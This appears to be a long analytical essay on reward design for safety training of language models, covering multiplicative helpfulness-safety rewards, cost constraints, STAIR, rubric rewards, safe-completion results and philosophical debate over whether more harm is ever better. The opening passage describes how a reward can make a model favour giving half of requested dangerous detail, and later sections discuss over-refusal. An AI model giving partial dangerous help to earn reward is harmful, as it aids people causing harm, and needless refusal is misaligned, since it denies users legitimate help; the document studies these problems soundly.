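For a dangerous request, this trade-off can make some harm pay. Suppose an answer includes a share t of the dangerous detail that the user wants, so that h = t and s = 1 − t. The reward t(1 − t) is highest at t = 0.5, and training would favour giving half the detail. OpenAI's helpfulness score reduces this incentive by also counting indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. If a good refusal has helpfulness a, and helpfulness rises evenly from there to 1 as the answer adds detail,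 the reward becomes

(a + (1 − a)t)(1 − t).

Its slope at t = 0 is 1 − 2a, so the best choice is to give no dangerous detail if a is at least 0.5, and a sixth of the detail if a is 0.4. The formula obeys the harm rule in both cases, but how much harm the trained model does depends on the helpfulness score given to refusals.

### Subtracting a cost

Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, restate its objective as the highest average reward for which the average cost is zero or less. The standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

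reward − λ × cost,

where λ is a multiplier that cannot be negative. The slope in cost is −λ whatever the helpfulness, so unhelpful answers do not escape the penalty as they do under the product.

Training raises λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it while the average is under. If the model meets the limit easily, λ can fall towards zero. More harm then still never raises the combined reward, but it barely lowers it.

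Because the limit applies to the average, harmless answers can also offset harmful ones. If 99 answers each have a cost of −0.1 and one has a cost of 9.9, the average is zero and the model meets the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues keep the limit on average cost but add a statistical test. They first train a candidate model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then use held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. With 1,000 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of 1 and 95% confidence, the measured average has to be below about −0.05 to meet a limit of zero. The test controls the risk of approving a model whose true average cost is too high, but it doesn't rule out individual answers with a very high cost.

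A limit also needs a zero point, which comparisons alone cannot supply because they identify only differences. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's loss that push costs up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons without these terms, so the meaning of the limit depends on the threshold the user chooses.

### Giving safety priority

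Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, use a formula that puts every safe answer above every unsafe one. Their method trains a language model to reason about risks before it answers. It searches through many possible chains of reasoning and uses the formula to rank the answers they lead to. Helpfulness H and safety S both run from −1 to 1, and S is positive for safe answers. The reward is

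R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2).

Since H + 2 is always at least 1, R is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The slope in safety is also H + 2, so the reward always rises with safety. The slope in helpfulness is S, so making an unsafe answer more helpful lowers its reward.

The formula belongs to a family that Zhang and colleagues derive from two of their requirements. Helpfulness should raise the reward of safe answers and lower that of unsafe ones, and the formula should reduce to helpfulness alone at some fixed level of safety, and to safety alone at some fixed level of helpfulness. The simplest members of the family are

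R = S·H + (1 − C)S,

with C between −1 and 1. C = −1 gives the STAIR reward. C = 0 gives S(H + 1), which is flat in safety when helpfulness is at its minimum, like OpenAI's product. C = 1 gives the plain product S·H, which breaks the harm rule. On this scale an unhelpful answer has a negative H, so it earns more as it becomes less safe, and an answer at −1 on both scores earns the maximum reward of 1. A product of helpfulness and safety obeys the harm rule only if helpfulness cannot be negative.

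The next table applies several formulas to the two answers from the product example. For the cost formula, cost is 1 − s. For STAIR, both scores are rescaled to range from −1 to 1.

| Reward | Helpfulness 0.4, safety 0.9 | Helpfulness 0.9, safety 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | **0.45** |
| Helpfulness minus cost, λ = 1 | 0.30 | **0.40** |
| Helpfulness minus cost, λ = 2 | **0.20** | −0.10 |
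| STAIR | **1.44** | 0.00 |
| Hard limit at safety 0.8 | **Allowed** | Rejected |
| Strict priority for safety | **Preferred** | |

STAIR still allows trade-offs between safe answers. If the more helpful answer had a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.5, its reward would be 1.68, the higher of the two. Strict priority rules this out because it uses helpfulness only to break ties in safety. If safety scores come in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, a weighted sum gives strict priority once the safety weight λ is above 10. With continuous scores, no finite λ is large enough, because a gain in helpfulness can always outweigh a small enough loss of safety.

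All six rows of the table obey the harm rule. Choosing between them means deciding how much harm a given amount of help can justify, which the rule doesn't specify. A major drawback of strict priority is that a model would have to refuse whenever refusing scored 0.01 safer. A hard limit avoids that but treats all answers above the threshold as equally safe.

STAIR's experiments do not show how much the formula matters. After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.41 to 0.88. But the model had also learned to reason before answering, and the main ablations vary the training data and the number of rounds but not the formula.

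### Rubrics

A rubric scores an answer on separate criteria, each with its own weight. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024, apply this to safety by breaking a policy into clauses and scoring each one. In a weighted sum, the slope in each criterion is its weight, so more harm never raises the reward if no violation has a positive weight. Developers who learn the weights from ranked answers have to constrain the violation weights to be zero or negative, because correlated criteria can otherwise get weights of the wrong sign, as in linear regression.

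Weights with the right sign may not stop more harm from raising the reward if the weights depend on the scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a small network that computes a positive weight for every criterion from the scores themselves. Suppose an answer scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for usefulness, with equal weights, for an average of 0.70. If safety falls to 0.4 and the network cuts its weight to a fifth of the other, the average rises to 0.82. Fixed weights, or a monotone network in place of the ordinary one, would prevent this.

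The wording of a criterion matters as much as its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and "pitfall" ones 0.9. The pitfall weight is positive because the criterion describes avoiding the mistake, as in "The response avoids misinformation". If the criterion were instead "The response contains misinformation" and kept the same weight, the reward would rise with misinformation. The weights also allow optional criteria to outweigh a pitfall, since meeting four of them adds 1.2 before normalisation and falling into one pitfall loses only 0.9.

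Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole rubric to a language model that returned one overall score. No formula determines how that score changes with harm, so nothing guarantees that more harm lowers it. Yet this version had the best results overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Developers who want the guarantee may therefore have to accept a somewhat less effective reward, at least with hand-picked weights.

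Some criteria make sense only if others hold. A penalty for leaving out a medical warning, for example, should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect the criteria in a graph and discount a criterion when the one it depends on, called its parent, is not met. They keep 60% of the criterion's effect if the dependence is weak, 20% if it is strong and none if the parent decides whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose the positive weights add up to 10 and a violation has a weight of −5. The violation normally lowers the reward by 0.5. If its parent is not met, it lowers the reward by 0.3, 0.1 or 0 in these three cases. The violation can never raise the reward, because Lv and colleagues don't let a penalty act as a parent.

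The harm rule can fail, though, when a positively phrased safety requirement is a parent. Suppose "gives safe advice" has a weight of 2, and a violation with a weight of −5 depends strongly on it. If the answer commits the violation but gives safe advice, the two criteria contribute 2 − 5 = −3. If it commits the violation and gives unsafe advice, they contribute −5 × 0.2 = −1. The less safe answer earns more because failing the requirement removes most of the penalty. The rules for building the graphs allow such a link, so a designer who wants the harm rule to hold would have to exclude it.

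Replacing a plain weighted sum with the graph raised a Qwen model's average score across medical, writing and legal tests from 66.4 to 72.6. A stricter version, which completely removed a criterion's effect whenever its parent failed, scored 64.0. These tests measure general answer quality, so the gain is not evidence of less harm.

Hard gates create larger flat regions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The paper applies this to questions about images, but a designer could make "gives no dangerous instructions" an essential criterion. An answer with one dangerous sentence would then earn zero, the same as an answer with a complete set of instructions. The paper's training method samples eight answers to each prompt and learns from the differences in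 their rewards. If all eight fail the gate, their rewards are equal, so the model does not learn to favour the least harmful answer.

Clipping flattens the reward in a similar way. Fan and colleagues take a typical low and a typical high score among the answers to a prompt and move any score outside this range to the nearer end. If the range is −4 to 6, answers that score −5 and −20 on avoiding harm both count as −4. This prevents one extreme score from deciding the ranking. With Mistral-7B as the judge, clipping increased the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 77.2%. A designer who worries most about extreme harm might still leave the harm criterion unclipped.

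Fan and colleagues also show that equal weights do not give criteria equal influence. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, the average difference between the judge's scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. If the gain is 10 for safety and 30 for usefulness, usefulness has three times the influence at equal weights. The designer can fix the direction of each effect, but the judge's scoring habits help determine how much harm usefulness can offset. Giving every criterion the same gain lowered the share of correctly ordered groups to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gains.

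### Results of safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair shared an architecture, pretraining data and training recipe similar to those of OpenAI's o4-mini, and differed only in safety training. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times, and an automated grader checked the answers.

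In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. In the production pair, GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

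External reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers per comparison. They used their own judgement of safety, without seeing OpenAI's policy. "Wins" is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which they found that model's answer more helpful.

| Pair | Training | Rated safe | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
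| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production | Safe completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

With safe completions, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was lower by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the controlled models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among the unsafe answers to these prompts, the grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's moderately or highly harmful.

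That last comparison can mislead, because a model can lower the share of its failures that are severe by adding mild ones. The reviewers' ratings avoid this problem because they cover all answers, and they are the best evidence that safe-completion training reduces serious harm as well as unnecessary refusals.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the product formula, even in the controlled pair. Safe-completion training also changed the earlier stage in which the model learns from example answers, teaching it to choose between answering directly, giving limited high-level guidance, and refusing with alternatives. OpenAI had also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user was asking for instructions to whether an answer would materially help someone do harm. No model in the comparison combined the new examples and policy with a different formula, such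 as a weighted sum. The production models also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

The automated helpfulness scale also favours safe completions. It gives a bare refusal the lowest score of 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives up to 3, so part of the improvement on malicious prompts comes from how the scale defines helpfulness. This objection applies less to the external reviewers' preferences.

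In the controlled pair, however, safe-completion training made answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably mild. A model rewarded for partial help would likely make such mistakes occasionally.

Other developers have used similar rewards. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's February 2025 documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for answers that both follow the policy and help more, but without an explicit formula. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Meta multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score to train a language model under five safety policies.

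Their results show the trade-off in practice. They compared three sources for the safety score: their own reward model, a general Llama chat model and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier. For a policy written for an Arab publisher of children's books, one training method produced these averages:

| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.62 | 4.46 | 2.76 |
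| Llama chat model | 0.92 | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | 0.77 | 4.75 | 3.60 |

The same pattern appeared under all five policies with this method. The new reward model led to higher safety and helpfulness than LlamaGuard. It led to lower safety than the chat model, but higher helpfulness and a higher combined score. Jiang and colleagues see this as a better balance because the chat model led to too many refusals. Someone who gives safety strict priority would prefer the chat model.

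### Training on ordered pairs

The reward model that Jiang and colleagues used in the product is itself an example of the second approach. The Configurable Safety Reward Model, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reads a written safety policy along with each conversation and scores how well the last answer complies. To teach it about severity, Jiang and colleagues trained it on the same kind of guideline pairs as in their test of existing models. They built the pairs in four steps:

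1. A language model lists specific kinds of violation within a category. For violence, one of them is "severed body parts".
2. The language model sorts the list from most to least severe.
3. It writes a series of guidelines. The first forbids only the most severe kind, the next forbids the two most severe kinds, and so on.
4. Two guidelines from the series, one stricter than the other, form a pair for judging the same answer.

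The guidelines often did not follow the intended order. A classifier should have marked fewer conversations as unsafe as the guidelines became more lenient, but it sometimes marked more. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's caution, since it did not always permit what its instructions allowed.

Jiang and colleagues therefore tested each pair on conversations that broke the category's standard rules. They took the n conversations that the classifier marked unsafe under the looser guideline and counted how many, k, it also marked unsafe under the stricter one. If the order is right, k should be close to n. They kept a pair only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true proportion, computed with the exact Clopper-Pearson method, was above 0.95.

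This test is hard to pass with a small sample. If every conversation passes, n must be at least 59, rising to 93 with one exception and 124 with two. Jiang and colleagues used up to 200 conversations per category from one data set and up to 100 from another, so a pair from the second could have at most one exception and still pass.

However, the test can't distinguish a stricter guideline from an equally strict one. If two guidelines mark the same conversations as unsafe, k equals n in both directions, and the pair passes regardless of which guideline is supposed to be stricter. The test also depends on how the classifier interprets the guidelines. This may help explain why the researchers found support for the intended order in only 85% of the retained pairs they checked by hand.

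Jiang and colleagues train on each pair with a Bradley-Terry loss, in which the "winner" should be the answer's safety score under the looser guideline. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since training on the printed loss would teach the model the reverse order. The next table shows how often different versions of the model ordered test pairs correctly. The policy variations in the last column add or remove whole categories of forbidden content.

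| Test pairs | Neither addition | Severity pairs | Severity pairs and policy variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, BeaverTails data | 58.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Guidelines, WildGuardMix data | 57.4% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| Answers, Safe-RLHF data | 66.1% | 76.6% | 76.3% |

Almost all the improvement came from the severity pairs. When trained without them, the model did worse on the BeaverTails pairs than the Llama chat model it started from, which ordered 60.5% correctly. Labelling answers as safe or unsafe evidently did not teach the model which violations were worse. But Jiang and colleagues built the guideline test pairs with the same procedure as the training pairs, so these results show that the model learned the intended order but do not show whether it would order other kinds of pairs equally well.

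Jiang and colleagues also credit the severity pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, the match between a model's scores and how often answers are safe. Their results only partly support this. On BeaverTails, the severity pairs reduced the calibration error from 0.056 to 0.049, and the policy variations then reduced it to 0.017. The variations also reduced the error more than the severity pairs did on a second data set, but on a third, the severity pairs reduced it and the variations then increased it.

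In another experiment, they required the two scores in a pair to differ by a minimum margin. For a smaller model, accuracy on unfamiliar policies, measured by the F1 score, fell from 0.89 with no margin to 0.84 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.76 with a margin of 1. A margin imposes a minimum size on the difference, but the pairs only show which guideline is stricter, not how much stricter it is.

The trained model still does not follow a policy completely. It marked 84% of answers as unsafe when the policy prohibited their content. Deleting the relevant prohibition lowered this rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing the prohibition with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8. Both changes were in the right direction, but the model evidently still relied partly on a general notion of harm that the written policy did not override.

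Where raters can judge the size of a difference, developers can use that information too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". In earlier methods, developers chose a number for each grade by hand. The developers of Llama 2, for instance, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds that divide the possible differences in reward into one interval per grade.

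Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and answer A has a reward 1 higher than answer B. In their probabilistic version, the chance that a rater calls A much better is 1 − σ(2 − 1), or 27%. The chance of "slightly better" is σ(2 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1), or 35%, and the chance of "about equal" is 20%. The rater prefers B the remaining 18% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. A second version drops the probability model and adds a penalty for each threshold that the reward difference falls on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes receive larger penalties.

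The ordered thresholds ensure that a larger difference in reward makes a strong preference more likely, but not that a more harmful answer gets a lower reward. That still depends on the raters' comparisons and on how the model generalises from them. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret for the harm rule, because a prediction of "about equal" counts as correct even when the rater found the safer answer slightly better.

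## Is "more harm is never better" true of human values?

Multiplying scores, as OpenAI does, subtracting a cost for harm, and giving safety strict priority all guarantee that the reward never rises with the harm score. This guarantee is useful only if more harm is never better according to the values that the reward should express. Moral philosophers have long debated the closely related question of whether a feature of an act, such as the injury it causes, always counts in the same direction.

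### The case for a constant direction

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argued that what we ought to do depends on several kinds of consideration that do not all reduce to one, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs we have done, showing gratitude, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving ourselves and not injuring anyone. Each gives rise to a prima facie duty, meaning that an act of that kind would be our actual duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. When two of these duties conflict, the more pressing one becomes our actual duty, but the other still counts. For example, someone who breaks a trivial appointment to help accident victims acts rightly, even though the promise to keep the appointment counted against doing so.

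Ross thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to help them. We would not generally think it justifiable, he wrote, to kill one person to keep another alive. But he offered no formula for how much stricter the duty not to injure is. He thought that when duties conflict, we can only study the situation and form an opinion. His theory has the same form as a ceteris paribus restriction, because it fixes the direction of each consideration but not its size.

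Ross wrote about kinds of act, not amounts of harm, but his account also supports the harm rule. If two acts are alike except that the second causes further injury, we have a prima facie duty to avoid that injury, and no other duty favours the second act. The second act therefore cannot be better than the first.

### Why changing weights do not refute the rule

The simplest way to formalise Ross's picture is to add up the considerations. If x stands for everything about an act except its harm h, its overall value would be

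V(x, h) = A(x) − w × h,

with the same positive weight w in every case. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the assumption that moral considerations combine in this way. Philosophers often rely on it when they argue from pairs of cases. In a famous pair by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, while another, who had planned to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. Kagan called such arguments contrast arguments, and *The Significance of Value Additivity* notes that many philosophers think they depend on additivity. If considerations interact, a difference that adds nothing in Rachels's pair could matter a great deal elsewhere.

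The harm rule doesn't need additivity. Let the weight depend on the circumstances:

V(x, h) = A(x) − w(x) × h.

Harm might have a weight of 5 when someone intends it and 1 when they only foresee it. More harm is still never better as long as the weight, w(x), is never negative. OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety is non-additive, since the penalty for a fall in safety is proportional to helpfulness.

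However, Kagan's argument does remove an easy defence of the rule, which is to point to cases where harm makes an act worse. If weights vary, harm could still make some other act better, no matter how many such cases there are.

### Can harm count in favour of an act?

Jonathan Dancy has argued that any reason can change direction from one case to another. He calls this view holism and the opposing view atomism. Under atomism, a reason must "retain the same polarity" in every other case (Dancy, quoted in Donnan 2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with a funny remark. Its being funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the company.

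Much of what holists describe is compatible with the harm rule. Some circumstances strengthen or weaken a reason, which changes the size of w(x) but not its sign. Others defeat the reason, so that w(x) is zero, which the rule also allows because its inequality is weak. Only a reversal, in which more harm makes an act better, breaks the rule.

Holism also doesn't imply that harm ever reverses direction in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that holism is a claim about what is possible, and it allows that some considerations in fact count the same way in every case. *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity 2002) defends a weaker view, on which some considerations change direction and others never do. Only examples can help to show whether harm is one of those that never change.

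Painful medical treatment is consistent with the rule because the rule compares treatments with the same result. If two treatments heal a broken bone equally well, the more painful one is never better. A problem arises only if a model has no separate input for the benefit. Stronger chemotherapy may cause more suffering but also save more lives, so ratings might rise with suffering because of the lives saved.

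Consent mostly changes how much a harm counts, and may reduce its weight to zero. A climber who knowingly chooses a dangerous route has less to complain about than a tourist whose guide hid the danger. But for consent to violate the rule that more harm is never better, the danger itself would have to make the climb better. Most climbers would probably accept a rope that removed the risk of death and left the difficulty unchanged. Some would refuse it because they value the danger itself, and for them the rule is false, at least if a person's own view determines what is good for that person.

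Fiction reverses the rule only if we count harm to fictional characters. A tragedy can be better for having more deaths in it, but those deaths injure nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar exception to the principle against lying, which loses its point in a game where deception is part of the fun. For fiction, h should measure a story's effects on real people. A thriller that contains working instructions for making a poison can be harmful even if nobody dies in it. Whether a harm score can make this distinction is a measurement question.

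Deserved punishment is the most serious counterexample. Ross himself recognised a duty to prevent people from having more happiness than they merit. On a retributive view, a wrongdoer deserves a certain amount of suffering, and a punishment that inflicts less is worse than one that inflicts that amount. One can hold this view and still think suffering is always bad in itself. G. E. Moore thought the pain of a punishment is as bad as any other pain, but that a crime with its punishment is less bad as a whole than the crime alone.

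Suppose a crime has a value of −10 and the criminal deserves three years in prison. Each year in prison subtracts 1 for the suffering, but each of the first three years also adds 2 because it makes the punishment fit the crime.

| Years in prison | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole | −10 | −9 | −8 | −7 | −8 | −9 |
| Closest values that obey the harm rule | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | −9 |

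Each year of suffering counts against the punishment, yet the total value rises until the third year. The argument from Ross fails here because other things are not equal. Up to three years, adding a year of suffering necessarily makes the punishment fit the crime better. Imposing the rule that more harm is never better would rate letting the criminal go as highly as the deserved sentence.

Many people reject retribution and think that punishment is justified only by its effects, such as deterring crime. For them, a sentence that deters equally well with less suffering is better, so the rule that more harm is never better holds. A developer who applies this rule to punishment therefore sides with them against retributivists. The same dispute arises on a smaller scale when a system recommends penalties for abusive users of a website.

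### Does redefining harm save the rule?

One could instead define harm so that the counterexamples no longer count as harm. If h is net harm, meaning harm minus benefit, a painful cure has a negative h. But calculating h requires someone to weigh pain against healing, and the rule was attractive because it needed only a direction. If the calculation includes everything that matters, the rule means only that an act that is worse overall is never better. If net harm covers only a person's own welfare, the rule has more content. It implies that leaving someone worse off on balance never improves an act when all else is equal, which a retributivist would still deny.

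If h measures only wrongful harm, it excludes deserved punishment as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even some philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept principles that link one moral concept to another, such as the principle that being just counts in an act's favour. Dancy rejects these too. In practice, a rater may not know whether a harm is wrongful until they have decided whether the act was right. The harm score would then repeat the verdict that the reward is supposed to learn.

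A useful test of a definition of harm is whether a rater can apply it without first deciding which answer is better overall. "Injury to someone who did not consent to the risk" largely passes this test, but "unjustified injury" does not.

Some philosophers go further and build every relevant circumstance into the reason itself. The reason against an act is then that it causes undeserved pain, without consent, for no benefit, and so on, rather than just that it causes pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that such a detailed reason may seldom occur twice. A shape restriction would have the same problem. If every case has its own kind of harm, no two cases differ only in the amount, and the rule doesn't rank any of them.

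A better option is to keep an ordinary definition of harm and restrict where the rule applies:

r(x, h + δ) ≤ r(x, h) unless x is a listed exception, such as a deserved punishment.

Holism allows a rule with listed exceptions, because a principle can describe when a reason changes direction. On one reading of Kant, for example, someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could complete such a list. If no one can, an architecture that enforces the rule at every input will sometimes enforce it where it is false. A penalty during training doesn't guarantee the rule, but it is closer to the view of some particularists that pain is bad by default and any exception needs an explanation.

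### Harms that people cannot rank

Even if harm always counts against an act, people may not be able to say which of two harms is greater. Losing one's privacy and breaking an arm have no obvious common scale. Harms to different people raise the same difficulty. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. Each policy is better for one person and worse for the other, so the rule that more harm is never better doesn't rank the policies.

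The share of pairs left unranked grows quickly with the number of kinds of harm. If two options differ independently on n kinds of harm, the chance that one is worse on every kind is 2^(1−n), which is 50% for two kinds, 12.5% for four and 0.2% for ten. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) likewise observe in *Ordinal regression revisited* that when a decision involves several criteria, direction alone usually can't rank most pairs of options.

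Leaving one pair of harms unranked can leave other pairs unranked too. Three levels of severity and three of reach give nine kinds of harm and 36 pairs, of which the natural partial order ranks 27. If people agree that a grave harm to one person, (3, 1), is worse than a slight harm to many, (1, 3), it follows that (3, 1) is also worse than (1, 2) and that (3, 2) is worse than (1, 3). That one judgement settles three of the nine unranked pairs.

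For an open pair, the restriction cannot correct noisy ratings, and nobody can test whether the model has the order right. The reward model still ranks the pair, because it gives every answer a single number. The order depends on the ratings or, if they provide little information, on the base model. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise reward functions because they are based on the assumption that people can compare everything. They suggest alternatives, including utilities with several components or a range of values, which can leave a pair unranked, but the usual training methods need one number.

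Putting all harms on one severity scale would remove the gaps, but people may disagree about where each harm belongs. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank AI harms by ordered categories because numerical scores are often arbitrary. They also cite evidence that curators of an incident database often disagreed about how severe an incident was.

### Learning the missing sizes from examples

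Since directions leave so much open, some methods combine them with a person's judgements about examples. An early one is UTA, which Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, introduced for decisions with several criteria. The person ranks a few familiar options, and the method looks for a value function that reproduces the ranking. As Greco and colleagues describe it, the function is a sum with one term per criterion,

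U(a) = u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a),

in which each term is made of straight segments and may never fall as its criterion improves. Every term is zero at its worst level, and the values at the best levels add up to 1. If the person ranks a above b, then U(a) must exceed U(b) by at least a small margin. A linear program finds the function that needs the smallest total correction to the options' values.

If no correction is needed, the ranking is compatible with the directions. Otherwise, Greco and colleagues suggest using more segments, asking the person to revise the ranking, or accepting an approximate fit. They do not suggest dropping a direction. Suppose someone ranks a more harmful answer above a less harmful one that is equally useful and the same on every other criterion. Adding segments cannot resolve this, so either the person changes the ranking or the method overrides part of it. Some later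 variants of UTA do allow a term to decrease.

Usually many functions fit the ranking, and UTA picks one. Greco and colleagues keep them all and call a necessarily at least as good as b only if every compatible function scores a at least as high as b. Before the person compares anything, this necessary ranking contains only what the directions imply, and each informative comparison adds to it. The method shows which conclusions follow from the person's judgements and which come from an arbitrary choice of function. It still assumes additivity, and Kagan's argument applies directly to that assumption.

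Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study trade-offs between people instead of criteria. They try to infer from a policymaker's past choices how that person weighs the interests of those affected. If uᵢ is the utility of person i, and wᵢ the weight that person receives, they assume that the policymaker maximises a power mean,

M = (w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p),

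where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. At p = 0, M is the weighted geometric mean. Lowering one person's utility never raises M, so every member of the family obeys a version of the harm rule. The other axioms behind the family, which include symmetry between people and indifference to the unit of measurement, reduce the choice to p and the weights.

We can learn a lot about p from a single comparison. Suppose two equally weighted people could have utilities of 4 and 1, or of 2 and 2. The equal distribution has a power mean of 2 for every p. The unequal one has a power mean of 2.5 at p = 1, 2 at p = 0, and 1.6 at p = −1. A policymaker who prefers the equal distribution must therefore have a p below zero. More harm is never better even at the extremes of p. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts. As p rises towards infinity, only the best-off person does,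 which *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes as largely representing unfairness.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows with log d for d people if the weights are known, and with d log d if they are not. If a share ρ of the comparisons is wrong at random, the number needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about six when ρ is 30%. They tested their algorithm with utility functions that earlier researchers had learned from 18 people involved in a food-donation service. With more comparisons and less noise, it recovered the weights more accurately, though its estimates of p were less stable. Because they generated the choices from a power mean, the test shows that the algorithm can recover such a function but doesn't show that real policymakers have one.

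| | UTA | Learned welfare functions |
|---|---|---|
| What the person provides | A ranking of familiar options | Past choices, or welfare scores |
| Fixed direction | Improving on a criterion never lowers value | Making one person better off never lowers welfare |
| Main added assumption | Criteria add up | Welfare is a power mean |
| What else it needs | A score on each criterion | Everyone's utility on a common scale |
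| Choices that break the direction | The person revises them, or the fit is approximate | The model treats them as errors |

### When ratings contradict the rule

Both methods keep the direction even when a person's judgements contradict it. Keeping an empirical restriction would be hard to defend against strong evidence. For example, a careful enough experiment could refute the claim that a higher dose never makes a poison safer. The harm rule is different because it is about how raters ought to score answers. If raters give higher scores to more harmful answers, the rule may misstate human values, or the raters may have made a mistake.

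A violation test can show that the rise is too large to be noise, but its null hypothesis concerns the average rating these raters would give, not the rating they should give. Researchers studying a poison can look for a better measure of toxicity, but for values the better measure would be somebody's further judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about expected utility theory, which requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

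Ross's theory suggests one way to divide authority between the rule that more harm is never better and the raters' judgement. He thought that we know the prima facie duties but can have only opinions about what to do when they conflict. On this view, the rule should prevail when two answers differ only in harm, and the raters' judgement should guide the trade-offs. Dancy would object that knowledge of particular cases comes first.

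Raters often depart from principles that seem clear. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured this with 21 principles that an earlier project had drawn up for chatbots. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged, one principle at a time, which answer followed the principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Some other pairs had a consensus, meaning that at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other. The table shows how often different annotators chose against such a consensus in two data sets, Safe-RLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

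| Annotator | HH-RLHF | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, general preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, asked which answer is more helpful | – | 20.0% |
| People, asked which answer is safer | – | 14.0% |
| Three reward models | 21–23% | 13–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The raters were not working from these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about harm, and some may have cared about something missing from the list. Buyl and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary, and Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* does too when it describes annotators as often overriding what the written rules would suggest. GPT-4o may also have misjudged the principles. Its low rate is not evidence against this, because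 it was being compared with its own judgements.

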